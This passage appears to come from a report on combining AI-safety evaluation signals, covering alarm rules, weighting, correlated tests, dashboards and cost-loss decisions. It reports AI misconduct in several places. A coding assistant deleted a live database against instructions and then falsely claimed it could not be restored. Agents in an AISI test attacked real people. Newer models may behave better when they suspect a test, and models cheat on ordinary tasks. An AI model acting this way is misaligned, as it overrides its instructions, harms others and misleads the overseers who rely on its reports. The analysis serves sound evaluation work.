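*Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) shows that this amounts to a weighted vote in which more reliable detectors count for more. Suppose a better test detects 90% of dangerous models and has a 5% false alarm rate, so its alarm has a likelihood ratio of 18. Two quiet results from the weaker tests have a combined ratio of one ninth. Together, the three results have a ratio of 2, which points towards danger, whereas a simple majority vote would have dismissed the alarm.

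*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) points out that turning the sum into a decision also requires knowing the starting probability and how bad each kind of mistake would be. The detection rates are usually the hardest part to work out. According to *Decision Fusion with Unknown Sensor Detection Probability* (2013), engineers can calculate a sensor's false alarm rate from its settings and background noise, but the detection rate depends on an event whose features they don't know. AI evaluators face a similar problem, although they can at least count false alarms by running a test on old, harmless models.

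### When the same evidence counts twice

Suppose two hacking tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 7, both raise an alarm. If the tests are independent, their combined likelihood ratio is 49, and the probability of danger rises from 5% to 72%. But if the second test repeats the first test's tasks with the names changed, its alarm was certain once the first had gone off, so the combined ratio is still 7 and the probability rises only to 27%.

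Most pairs of tests are probably somewhere in between. Say the second test repeats the first one's result half the time, because they share tasks, and is independent otherwise. After a first alarm, the chance of a second is 85% for a model with the capability and 55% for a model without it. The second alarm has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5, and the two alarms together bring the probability to 36%. The general rule is to weight each new result by its likelihood ratio *given the results already known*.

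Composite indices have the same problem. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Union Joint Research Centre, 2008) explains that when two indicators measure the same thing, that thing gets their combined weight. If an index contains six hacking tests and two biology tests, all weighted equally, hacking makes up three quarters of the index, even if its designers didn't intend that.

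The OECD advises against relying on correlation alone to detect double counting among indicators. In an index of countries' readiness for e-business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, but it was still debatable whether they measured the same thing. Correlations between AI tests are an especially poor guide because newer models do better on nearly everything, so even two error-free tests would correlate strongly. Evaluators need to know whether the tests' *errors* are correlated. Shared tasks, shared grading software or the same elicitation methods are more direct signs of that.

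### Equal weights and fitted weights

If the signals are numbers instead of alarms, monitors have to decide how much weight to give each one in an average. Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, using each set's past errors to choose the weights. They found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set.

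A small example shows how much the choice of weights matters. Suppose that two forecasts have independent errors with standard deviations of 3 and 4. If the better forecast gets a weight of $w$, the variance of the combined error is

$$9w^2 + 16(1-w)^2$$

This is lowest when $w$ is 0.64, which gives a standard deviation of 2.4. Equal weights give 2.5, so the perfect weights are hardly any better.

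In practice, the forecaster has to estimate the best weights. With only ten past errors from each source, the estimate of $w$ would typically be off by about 0.14 (if the errors follow a normal distribution). Equal weights are off by the same amount, since 0.64 − 0.5 = 0.14. Fitted weights therefore start to do better than equal weights only with more than about ten past forecasts from each source, and they reduce the typical error by at most 0.1. If the forecaster also has to estimate how the two errors correlate, fitted weights need even more data to do better.

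Economists have found this pattern so often that they call it the "forecast combination puzzle". Sophisticated weights should beat a plain average, but they usually don't, according to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute this to the error in estimating the weights from limited data. That error can explain the puzzle only if even the best weights would improve little on a plain average, and the review cites calculations by Graham Elliott showing that this is often the case. Changing conditions also make fitted weights less reliable, as *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) notes. Weights fitted to last year's AI tests may be out of date once some of the tests are saturated.

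The plain average isn't always the best way to combine forecasts. Winkler and Makridakis (1983), in a paper also called *The Combination of Forecasts*, tried five ways of estimating weights, and two of them did better than the plain average.

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, found that equal weights also did well in predictions about people. In one dataset, psychology professors at the University of Oregon had rated 111 of their graduate students. Dawes tried to predict these ratings from each student's admission test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their previous college. When he put the three measures on a common scale and added them with equal weights, the total had a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings. Weights fitted to half of the students gave a correlation of only 0.38 on new cases.

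The admissions committee's judgments had a correlation of just 0.19. This is the least reliable of the three figures because only 23 students had comparable committee ratings, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.6.

Dawes thought that experts are good at knowing which variables to look at and bad at combining them. In a study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical combination of the features the same doctors recorded did. This suggests that in AI monitoring, experts should choose the tests and say what a high score means, and a fixed formula should be used to combine the scores.

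Dawes's rule of thumb is that fitted weights beat equal weights only when there are at least 15 to 20 cases per indicator. Fitting weights to ten tests of a dangerous capability would therefore require at least 150 to 200 models already known to have or lack that capability, and no such collection exists. Dawes argued that equal weights are still usable when the outcome can't be measured, as long as people know whether a higher score on each indicator makes the outcome more or less likely. However, nobody can check how well equal weights work in that case.

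### Where equal weights fail

Fitted weights predict better than equal weights when there are enough data to estimate them well. Another of Dawes's datasets had 11 personality scores for each of 861 psychiatric patients, which were used to predict whether doctors would diagnose neurosis or psychosis. On new cases, predictions using fitted weights had a correlation of 0.46 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.34 for equal weights.

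Equal weights also fail when one indicator is much worse than another. If two indicators have independent errors, and one's typical error is more than about 1.7 times the other's, averaging them equally is less accurate than using the better one alone. For example, if the errors have standard deviations of 2 and 10, the error of the average has a standard deviation of 5.1, so adding the poor test to the good one for balance would more than double the error.

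An indicator that points the wrong way distorts an equal-weight average even more. If a developer trains a model to refuse questions about viruses, the average will count the refusals as evidence that the model lacks the knowledge to answer.

### Alarm rules for three tests

Many decisions need a yes or no, and people often reach it by counting alarms. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual options for sensors: an alarm if any detector goes off, if all do, if a majority do, or if at least $k$ out of $n$ do. *Heart Rate Variability and Respiration Signal as Diagnostic Tools* (2016) discusses such rules for detecting sepsis in newborn babies. If all the tests are equally good and independent, counting alarms works as well as the ideal sum, which then depends only on how many went off.

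With three independent tests that each have 70% detection and 10% false alarms, at least one goes off for a dangerous model with probability 1 − 0.3³, or 97%. For a harmless model the figure is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. All three go off with probability 0.7³ for a dangerous model and 0.1³ for a harmless one. The table applies the rules to a thousand models, of which 50 have the capability:

| Rule | Detection | False alarms | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged |
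|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 70% | 10% | 15 | 95 |
| Any of three | 97% | 27% | 1 | 257 |
| Two of three | 78% | 3% | 11 | 27 |
| All three | 34% | 0.1% | 33 | 1 |

The two-of-three rule has lower rates of both kinds of error than a single test. The other two rules each lower one error rate but raise the other. Bova and colleagues could safely use what is in effect an any-of rule because their model of a testing programme has no false alarms.

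Shared error pulls all three rules back towards the single test. Suppose that half the time one common factor, such as the testers' software, makes all three tests give the same result, and that they are independent otherwise. This gives any two tests a correlation of 0.5 among dangerous models and among harmless ones. Each cell shows detection and then false alarms:

| Rule | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical |
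|---|---|---|---|
| Any of three | 97%, 27% | 84%, 19% | 70%, 10% |
| Two of three | 78%, 3% | 74%, 6% | 70%, 10% |
| All three | 34%, 0.1% | 52%, 5% | 70%, 10% |

The all-of rule changes the most when the tests are not independent. Its false alarms become about 50 times as common, so three alarms raise the probability of danger from 5% to only 35%, not the 95% that independence would give. If none of the three tests raises an alarm, the probability falls to 1% instead of 0.2%. An evaluator who wrongly assumes independence will be too confident whenever the tests agree.

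A shared error can also cause misses without changing the false alarm rate. If weak elicitation hides the capability from every test in 20% of dangerous models, tests with that elicitation can't detect more than 80% of them, however many are run. The any-of rule would still flag 27% of harmless models. A fourth test with the same elicitation would add false alarms without finding any of the hidden cases, so the money would be better spent on improving the elicitation.

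### How an average can hide a dangerous peak

The tests discussed so far all concern one capability. Averaging across different capabilities raises another problem, because good results in some areas can offset a bad result in another. The OECD calls this *compensability*. Its handbook compares two imaginary countries, one with scores of 21, 1, 1 and 1, and the other with four scores of 6. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, although conditions in the two countries would be very different.

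The OECD suggests the geometric mean as a partial remedy. The geometric mean of four scores is the fourth root of their product, which is 2.14 for the uneven country and still 6 for the even one. Low scores are bad in that example, so the country with three of them should get a lower combined score.

Danger scores work the other way round, and copying the remedy would make matters worse. Suppose that model P scores 90 out of 100 for danger in hacking and 10 in each of three other areas, while model Q scores 30 in all four:

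| Way of combining | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 30 | 30 |
| Geometric mean of the danger scores | 17 | 30 |
| 100 minus the geometric mean of the safety margins | 48 | 30 |
| Highest score | 90 | 30 |

The geometric mean makes P look *safer* than Q. To penalise a single high score, the developer could first convert each danger score into a safety margin by subtracting it from 100. P's margins are 10, 90, 90 and 90, and their geometric mean is 52, compared with 70 for Q. Subtracting 52 from 100 gives P an overall danger score of 48, but even this doesn't show much about how good P is at hacking.

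The handbook also describes methods that allow no offsetting, but these can hide a peak too. One compares countries in pairs and counts how many indicators favour each, ignoring the size of the differences. Q is more dangerous than P in three of the four areas, so it would rank as more dangerous overall. Taking the highest score reveals the peak, and so does giving each area its own danger threshold, as Google DeepMind does.

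Taking the highest score tends to overstate a model's true score, because it favors areas where measurement error happened to raise the result. If a model's true score is 30 in all four areas and each measurement has a standard deviation of 10, the highest of the four will be about 40 on average. With twenty areas, it will be nearly 50. Averaging several good tests within each area before taking the highest score reduces this problem.

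Sometimes the low scores should count more than the high ones. If the four numbers were success rates on four steps of a single attack, and every step had to work, P would succeed 0.09% of the time (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) and Q 0.81%, nine times as often. But if a human attacker could do the three steps that P is bad at, P would be the more useful model. The right formula depends on how the abilities combine to cause harm, which the scores don't show.

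### Warning levels for loss of control

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, has proposed a counting rule for a different danger, loss of control. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) defines this as a hypothetical state in which an AI system departs so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent or reverse the results. The rule is based on a method that intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to watch for signs of attack. Its seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation (competently pursuing a goal the developers didn't intend) and gradual drift in behaviour.

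The warning levels run from 0 (no observed signs) to 5 (an emergency in which controls have fundamentally failed). Level 1 covers signs seen only in research or controlled tests, and level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use. Two or more indicators in the same system or context are grounds for level 3, and three or more in a single case are grounds for level 4. One of the scheme's creators says in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* that the levels should help policymakers see when to pause and intervene.

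Raising the level when indicators converge makes sense if they are at least partly independent, but the definitions of these seven overlap. Self-preserving behaviour includes concealing errors, deception includes leaving out key information, and scheming includes planning to evade oversight, so one act of concealment could count as all three.

This happens in the institute's own first example. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly claimed that the data couldn't be restored. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list this behaviour under three indicators: deception, self-preservation and scheming. Finding three indicators in one case points to level 4. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also call the event isolated and quickly contained, which sounds like level 2. The wording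 of the levels leaves unclear whether a case must meet every condition for a level or just one.

Searching many incidents for a single striking case also produces false alarms. Suppose each of the seven indicators independently has a 10% chance of being wrongly recorded in any ordinary software failure. Only 2.6% of such failures would appear to show three or more indicators, but the chance that a hundred failures include at least one such case is 93%. If the indicators' definitions overlap, the chance that any one failure appears to show three or more would probably be higher.

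Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call the scheme conceptual and take no position on the current level. They based it mainly on four closed expert meetings, along with interviews and two crisis exercises. They give no error rates for the indicators and no evidence that a system showing three of them is closer to loss of control than a system showing one. Detection rates can't be measured for an event that hasn't happened, but parts of the scheme could be tested now. Several analysts could label the same incidents independently, to see how often they agree and how often they give an ordinary software bug three labels.

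## When is one result enough to act on?

Averaging scores, counting alarms and discounting shared error all limit how much one result can change a conclusion. That is usually sensible, but it can be a mistake when the result demonstrates that a model can do something dangerous. If a model has carried out a dangerous task once in ten attempts, it is capable of the task, though unreliable at it. That unreliability may not matter to an attacker who can keep trying.

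### Successes and failures

A success shows that a model can do a task, while a failure shows only that this attempt failed. If a capable model succeeds in a share $q$ of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, then $n$ failures in a row have a likelihood ratio of

$$(1-q)^n$$

Suppose $q$, a capable model's chance of succeeding on each attempt, is 5%. Twenty failures then have a likelihood ratio of 0.36, which lowers a 50% belief that the model is capable to only 26%. It takes 59 failures to bring the ratio below one in twenty. A single success shows that the model is capable, provided that a model without the ability could never succeed.

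A model can also fail because it barely tried. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes prompts that Anthropic's researchers used while looking for flaws in encryption methods. In one, they complain that the models tend to assume a problem is impossible and "don't try" without a lot of prompting. With that prompting, Claude found flaws in a signature scheme called HAWK and in a weakened version of the AES cipher. A tester who had accepted the first refusal would have recorded a failure.

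A single result can be enough to act on only when the model has done the dangerous task itself, or something very close to it. Passing a test of a prerequisite, such as a knowledge quiz, is weaker evidence than failing one, because the model may still lack other abilities the task requires.

One apparent success on a dangerous task may be weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that 30% of models with a dangerous capability appear to demonstrate it in testing. If 0.3% of models without it also appear to, because of a grading error, a leaked solution or help from a person, the likelihood ratio is 100, and an apparent success raises the probability that a model has the capability from 5% to 84%. If 3% of them do, the ratio is 10 and the probability rises to only 34%. So before treating a success as conclusive, evaluators need to find out what help the model had, whether the result repeats and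 how closely the task matches the danger.

### The factoring of RSA-896

RSA is a widely used encryption method in which each user publishes a large number, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can read the user's messages. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of such numbers as a challenge (Scientific American). In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) reports factoring the list's 896-bit number "with Claude" on 19 September 2026.

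Stephen Weis published the two primes, so anyone can check his claim by multiplying them, which any computer can do in an instant. There is practically no chance of a false alarm about whether someone has factored this number.

Claude's share of the achievement is harder to judge. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), Weis, who works at Anthropic, used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. The run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, or roughly 1,100 GPUs running at once. Claude therefore had a specialist, a working program and a lot of hardware. The result shows that Claude can help an expert make a known method much faster, but not that it could help a novice do the same or that it can invent a better method.

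The result has been repeated with other numbers. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) describes it as the second of two records. Eric Lu of the software company Cognition had factored an 862-bit number earlier that month, also with an AI agent, and in November he factored an 895-bit number. These cases make luck an unlikely explanation, but they involved an expert and many GPUs, so they don't show how well an AI system would do without them.

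The biggest gap is between the task and the danger, because the usual size of an RSA key today is 2,048 bits. With the best publicly known method for ordinary computers, the work needed to factor a number $N$ grows roughly in proportion to

$$\exp\left(1.923\,(\ln N)^{1/3}(\ln\ln N)^{2/3}\right)$$

By this formula, RSA-896 was about seven times as hard as the 829-bit record from 2020. The monitoring website *Is RSA broken?* (2026) uses the same formula to estimate how much further there is to go:

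| Size of number | Work compared with RSA-896 | Approximate GPU-years |
|---|---|---|
| 896 bits | 1 | 30 |
| 1,024 bits | 30 | 900 |
| 1,536 bits | 3 million | 90 million |
| 2,048 bits | 35 billion | 1 trillion |

These rough extrapolations omit practical obstacles such as limited memory, but a factor of 35 billion leaves a lot of room for error. According to the website, the 2026 records came from faster engineering, not a mathematical break.

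The task was much closer to a real danger for anyone who still uses a 1,024-bit key. By the estimate in the table, 2,048 GPUs could factor such a key in about five months. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's AI agents and human cryptographers found two ways in November to make attacks on these keys cheaper. So the record could reasonably alarm the owner of an old system, even if the owner of a new one stays fairly calm.

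### What the headlines suggested

Ivezic's headline is accurate, but a reader who doesn't know how 896 bits compare with 2,048 could easily conclude that RSA had been broken. Scientific American's headline for the earlier record called it a crypto crack, although the article explained that the number was tiny compared with those used in modern cryptography.

By late November, social media users were claiming that Anthropic had broken RSA, a widely used encryption system. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen the unpublished result behind the rumour, replied that the result was very significant but didn't concern RSA, according to EconoTimes' *Kobeissi Says Anthropic Cryptography Result Does Not Concern RSA* (2026). It instead concerned *lattice* cryptography, the basis of newer standards designed to resist future quantum computers.

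People who took the correction as proof that current encryption was safe also went too far. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and were different from the lattice findings. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, but they didn't name the affected systems and are withholding their methods.

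Outsiders therefore can't tell whether RSA is affected. If it is, the factor of 35 billion may be far too large, because it assumes that attackers use the known method. On 1 December, *Is RSA broken?* answered "No". It changes its answer only after someone publishes the factors of a 2,048-bit number or recognised cryptographers confirm a break. This rule works well against false alarms, but it can't warn of an attack that its discoverers keep secret.

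### The cost-loss rule

What to believe about a result and what to do about it are separate questions. The *cost-loss rule*, which is common in weather forecasting, connects them. Suppose that a precaution costs $C$ and would prevent a loss of $L$, and that without it the loss occurs with probability $p$. Doing nothing has an expected cost of $pL$, so the precaution is worthwhile when

$$pL > C, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

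If the loss from missing a dangerous capability would be 20 times the burden of the precaution, the precaution is justified when the probability of the capability is above 5%. An alarm that raises the probability to 27%, as in the first worked example, is therefore enough to act on, even though the capability is probably absent.

The thousand models in that example show how much a mediocre test can be worth. Of the 50 dangerous models, the test caught 35, and it also flagged 95 harmless ones. Assume for now that every dangerous model causes the loss unless someone takes the precaution:

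| Policy | Cost of precautions | Losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never take the precaution | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Always take it | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Take it only after an alarm | 130 | 300 | 430 |

Almost three quarters of the alarms are false, and acting on all of them still cuts the total cost by more than half.

The assumption in the table matters because a model can have a dangerous capability without anyone using it to do harm. If only one capable model in four would lead to the loss, a 27% chance of the capability means about a 7% chance of harm, barely above the 5% bar. If only one in ten would, the chance of harm is 2.7%, and the precaution isn't justified. If the precaution would prevent only half of the loss, the bar doubles to 10%.

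The same belief can also justify one precaution and not another. A 27% chance of harm easily justifies extra monitoring that costs 1, but not a delay that costs 8, which would require a 40% chance. Temporary precautions are often a good first response to an alarm, since they limit the loss while evaluators check the result.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

The response to the cryptography findings roughly followed this logic. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of cryptographers judged that Anthropic's new attack on the lattice standards needed a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than older attacks, which were already far from practical. But the group thought improvements were likely and recommended some fairly modest precautions: using the highest security level each application can support, combining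 schemes based on different mathematics, and designing systems so that a scheme is easy to replace.

A single alarming result can prompt a precaution that increases the danger. The group also recommended continuing the move to the new standards, but someone who had heard only that Anthropic had found a weakness in them might have delayed the move, and so relied for longer on older systems that a quantum computer could break far more easily.

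Similarly, American security agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" from the weaknesses in existing systems, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, but the National Security Agency (NSA) still told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. One reason for urgency, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, is that systems bought today may rely on the same cryptography for years.

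Eisele gives another example. An attacker can save an encrypted file now and read it once the key becomes breakable. If a design must stay secret for ten years, the relevant risk is that someone breaks the encryption at any point in that time. A 1% chance each year would add up to nearly 10%, which is above a 5% threshold even though a single year's risk is well below it.

### When repeated false alarms make people stop listening

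In Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA argues that institutions often dismiss warnings because acting before danger is certain seems costly or alarmist. The article's examples include the September 11 attacks, the Challenger disaster and the Fukushima nuclear accident, all of which followed warnings. It proposes a weekly government council that would consider the most dangerous plausible explanation of recent signals and what to do if it were true.

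That question is useful for deciding what to investigate but not for estimating a probability, because someone can usually invent a frightening explanation for a handful of incidents. The historical examples also include only warnings that came before disasters. To judge how often such warnings are right, we would also need to count the ones that no disaster followed. The former official does accept that not every warning justifies drastic action.

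False alarms may lead people to stop responding, which the simple rule doesn't account for. In the example with a thousand models, a stricter test might catch 25 of the 50 dangerous models and flag only 19 harmless ones. If people act on every alarm, the stricter test has a total loss of 544, compared with 430 for the original. But if the original test's false alarms lead people to ignore more than one in five of its alarms, the stricter test is better.

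Research on tornado warnings gives mixed evidence about the strength of this effect. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a higher share of warnings were false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. These areas may differ in other ways, but the study measured actual casualties.

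*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such effect in four surveys with 4,162 participants in the southeastern United States. About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, yet a county's actual share of them didn't predict whether its residents took protective action. This is somewhat reassuring, although people's accounts of how they respond are weaker evidence than casualties.

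LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, had participants decide whether to salt roads before a possible frost. Slightly reducing the share of false alarms did not significantly change how often participants followed the advice they received, but adding the probability of frost improved both compliance and the quality of their decisions. An AI evaluator could likewise report "a 27% chance" that a capability is present instead of "danger". Readers would then expect the capability to be absent in most such cases.

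None of these studies involved AI evaluators, who see fewer alarms than residents of tornado country and have more time to check each one. For them, the more certain harm is probably diverted attention. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that the cryptography warnings caused confusion even among professionals, though the experts still advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly.

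### Replaying an alarming event

A single alarming event shows that something can happen but gives almost no idea how often it does. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) faced this problem in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine hacking evaluation and found that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project.

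The institute had given the models open internet access and switched off some safety filters. The incident was therefore strong evidence of what a model could do under those conditions, but weaker evidence about the same model with its usual safeguards.

The institute first looked for other cases by reviewing 122 runs across seven models, and it flagged 19 of them (Lagonsin, 2026, *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*). That is about 16%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 23% if the runs were independent. The flagged runs show that the event wasn't the only one of its kind, but 16% isn't the probability that Mythos 5 will attack someone, because the figure combines different models and acts of different severity.

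AISI then replayed the scenario under varied conditions and measured how often the models attacked. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower the attack rate, which counts against the explanation that it attacked because it hadn't understood the target was real. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful, so its answers about harm were a poor guide to what it would do.

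It takes many replays to show whether a change in conditions matters. If a model attacks in 10 of 50 replays, its true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 33%. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between rates of 10% and 20% requires about 200 replays under each condition. A rate from replays also applies only to the scenario replayed. If a model attacks in 20% of replays but meets a comparable situation in one task out of 10,000, the overall rate is one attack in 50,000 tasks.

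Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may have become safer, or they may have behaved better because they suspected a test. Researchers could check by making the scenario harder to recognise as a test and seeing whether the attack rate stays low.

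## How can a dashboard keep one metric from dominating?

Most people who follow AI risks are more likely to look at a dashboard, which collects many indicators in a single page or report, than to replay a scenario 200 times or work out a likelihood ratio. The dashboard's designers decide how prominent each indicator is and whether to combine the indicators into an overall verdict.

### What public dashboards show

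Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models in early December 2026. It sorts its results into nine risk areas, such as biological misuse and loss of control. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, keeps the test questions private so that they stay out of training data. The home page has no overall score, but it does give some results for the newest models:

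| | Chemical safeguards broken | Biological safeguards broken | Cheated on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

These tests measure safeguards and behaviour, not what a model can do. GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% is a sign that it rarely gives forbidden help with chemical weapons, but it could still have the knowledge.

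The figures for safeguards are also the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If attempts were independent and equally likely to work, someone who made 50 would have about a 50% chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards at least once, and about a 95% chance with Gemini 4 Neon's. A headline about Gray Swan's public competition in November 2026 could have used either the 2.8% of attempts that broke a model's safeguards or the 26% of the 4,508 participants who managed it at least once.

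News coverage can reduce a dashboard to one finding even if its designers avoid an overall score. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) covered a tracker that appears to be Gray Swan's, under a headline about open models faring worst.

Other dashboards have an overall score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines five tests of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A single score is convenient for choosing a product, but it can't show which kind of mistake a model makes. In a plain average, a model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 75% of harmless ones would get the same score as a model that refuses 75% and answers 95%.

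The British government wanted a summary that would "cut through hype and misinformation", according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The result, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, draws on two years of tests of more than 30 AI systems. It has separate charts for hacking, chemistry and biology, safeguards and other areas, many of them with error bars. It leaves out the names of models and companies, as well as the details of high-risk tasks. (Later posts do name models. In one, AISI reports on two Chinese models and keeps their results on short hacking tasks apart from those on simulated networks.)

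Many of the report's charts have a line for the best model so far. That line can never go down, so a lucky score stays on it until a higher one replaces it. If AISI measured five equally good models with a standard error of 3 points each, the top score would be about 3.5 points too high on average.

In one vivid result from the report, an expert needed 10 minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and over 7 hours, about 40 times as long, for a model released six months later. AISI warns that progress can seem rapid or very muted depending on the systems and types of request measured. Biological misuse is one of the best-defended areas, and AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

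AISI also says not to read the report as a forecast, and one of its figures was soon out of date. In the December 2025 report, AISI said that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. By February 2026, it put the doubling time at 4.7 months.

### What developers commit to monitoring

Developers could add evidence that outside testers don't have, but few promise to collect it. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies' safety frameworks on whether they commit the companies to monitoring risk factors other than their own models' capabilities, such as the growing use of AI in successful cyberattacks. Ten companies scored 10% or less. Google DeepMind scored 50%, partly for considering how much AI speeds up its own research, and Meta scored 25%.

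Two researchers produced these scores by dividing the 65 criteria between them and rating every framework, and two others reviewed the ratings. A rating of 0% means the framework doesn't mention the topic, 50% means it covers the topic moderately well, and 100% means its coverage is exemplary. The overall score is a weighted average in which risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance count equally.

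Monitoring outside conditions makes up 10% of a category that makes up 30% of a larger one, which in turn makes up 65% of risk analysis:

$$0.10 \times 0.30 \times 0.65 \times 0.25 \approx 0.005$$

A company that went from ignoring outside conditions to monitoring them perfectly would raise its overall score by only half a percentage point. Anyone worried about this weakness has to look at the score for that criterion.

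The study covers what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. Some of it is also out of date. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026, and Google DeepMind has since revised its framework too.

Stelling and colleagues put Meta (21%) just above Google DeepMind (20%), but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks Meta fourth, behind Google DeepMind. The index covers much more than the frameworks, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that its grades don't certify how safely individual models perform. A developer's good grade is therefore no reason to discount an alarming test of its model.

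### Grouping indicators by source of error

Gray Swan groups its tests by type of danger, which helps readers see which dangers a model might pose, but not which results could be wrong for the same reason. The chemical and biological tests use the same kinds of attack, so if these attacks are weaker than a determined criminal's, both scores will understate the danger.

A dashboard can prevent double counting by grouping indicators according to how they might go wrong. For example, it could separate automated tests, trials with human participants and records of real use. If there are eight automated tests, one trial and one record of use, a plain average gives the automated tests 80% of the weight. Weighting the three groups equally reduces that to a third.

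AISI's work on biology shows why the groups are worth separating. AI models grade many of its automated tests, so a grading fault could inflate a whole set of scores. But AISI also ran a trial in which non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol as people with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). It then checked some AI-written protocols in a real laboratory, where whether an experiment works doesn't depend on the grader.

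Metrics in the same group can share large errors. When AISI spent two weeks improving the software and instructions around one model, the model's success rate on hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Adding more hacking tasks to the old set-up wouldn't have revealed that it understated the model's ability.

The main drawback of weighting groups equally is that a small, noisy trial may count as much as eight precise tests. Groups can also share errors. For instance, if a model refuses to discuss viruses, both the automated tests and the trials will understate its knowledge.

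Records of real use are often confidential. In an interview summarised in Mogensen and Stockton's *Beyond benchmarks*, Ajeya Cotra suggests measures that AI companies could report, such as the share of code changes that AI mostly wrote and also mostly reviewed. She also wants more randomised trials of how AI affects productivity, since results so far are mixed.

Companies could send such figures to a third party that publishes only an industry total, but Cotra thinks there are so few leading companies that people would guess each company's figures. They could also report confidentially to a government agency. Cotra is sceptical of this too, because a small agency might struggle to interpret the data or raise an alarm that others would believe.

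### Fixing weights, triggers and dates in advance

If people choose weights or thresholds after seeing the results, they can usually find ones that support the conclusion they wanted. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests, and the final framework, published in August, no longer had those thresholds. The timing doesn't prove that the results caused the change, but a threshold that a company can drop after its model exceeds it gives outsiders little protection.

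Developers can also choose when to publish a result. They usually announce benchmark scores when they release a model, so a company could have a far better model internally for months without outsiders knowing. Cotra suggests that companies publish their highest internal scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months.

Fixed rules become outdated, as a COVID-19 threshold for hospital admissions set in 2020 would have by 2022. A dashboard's operators can change its rules if they publish a reason for each change and report verdicts on the next few models under both the old and new rules. Stelling and colleagues found that without such records, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a weakened commitment. There is no direct evidence yet that firmer rules make AI safer. Stelling and colleagues assume a link between better frameworks and lower risk, but they don't test it.

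### Showing intervals and marking ceilings

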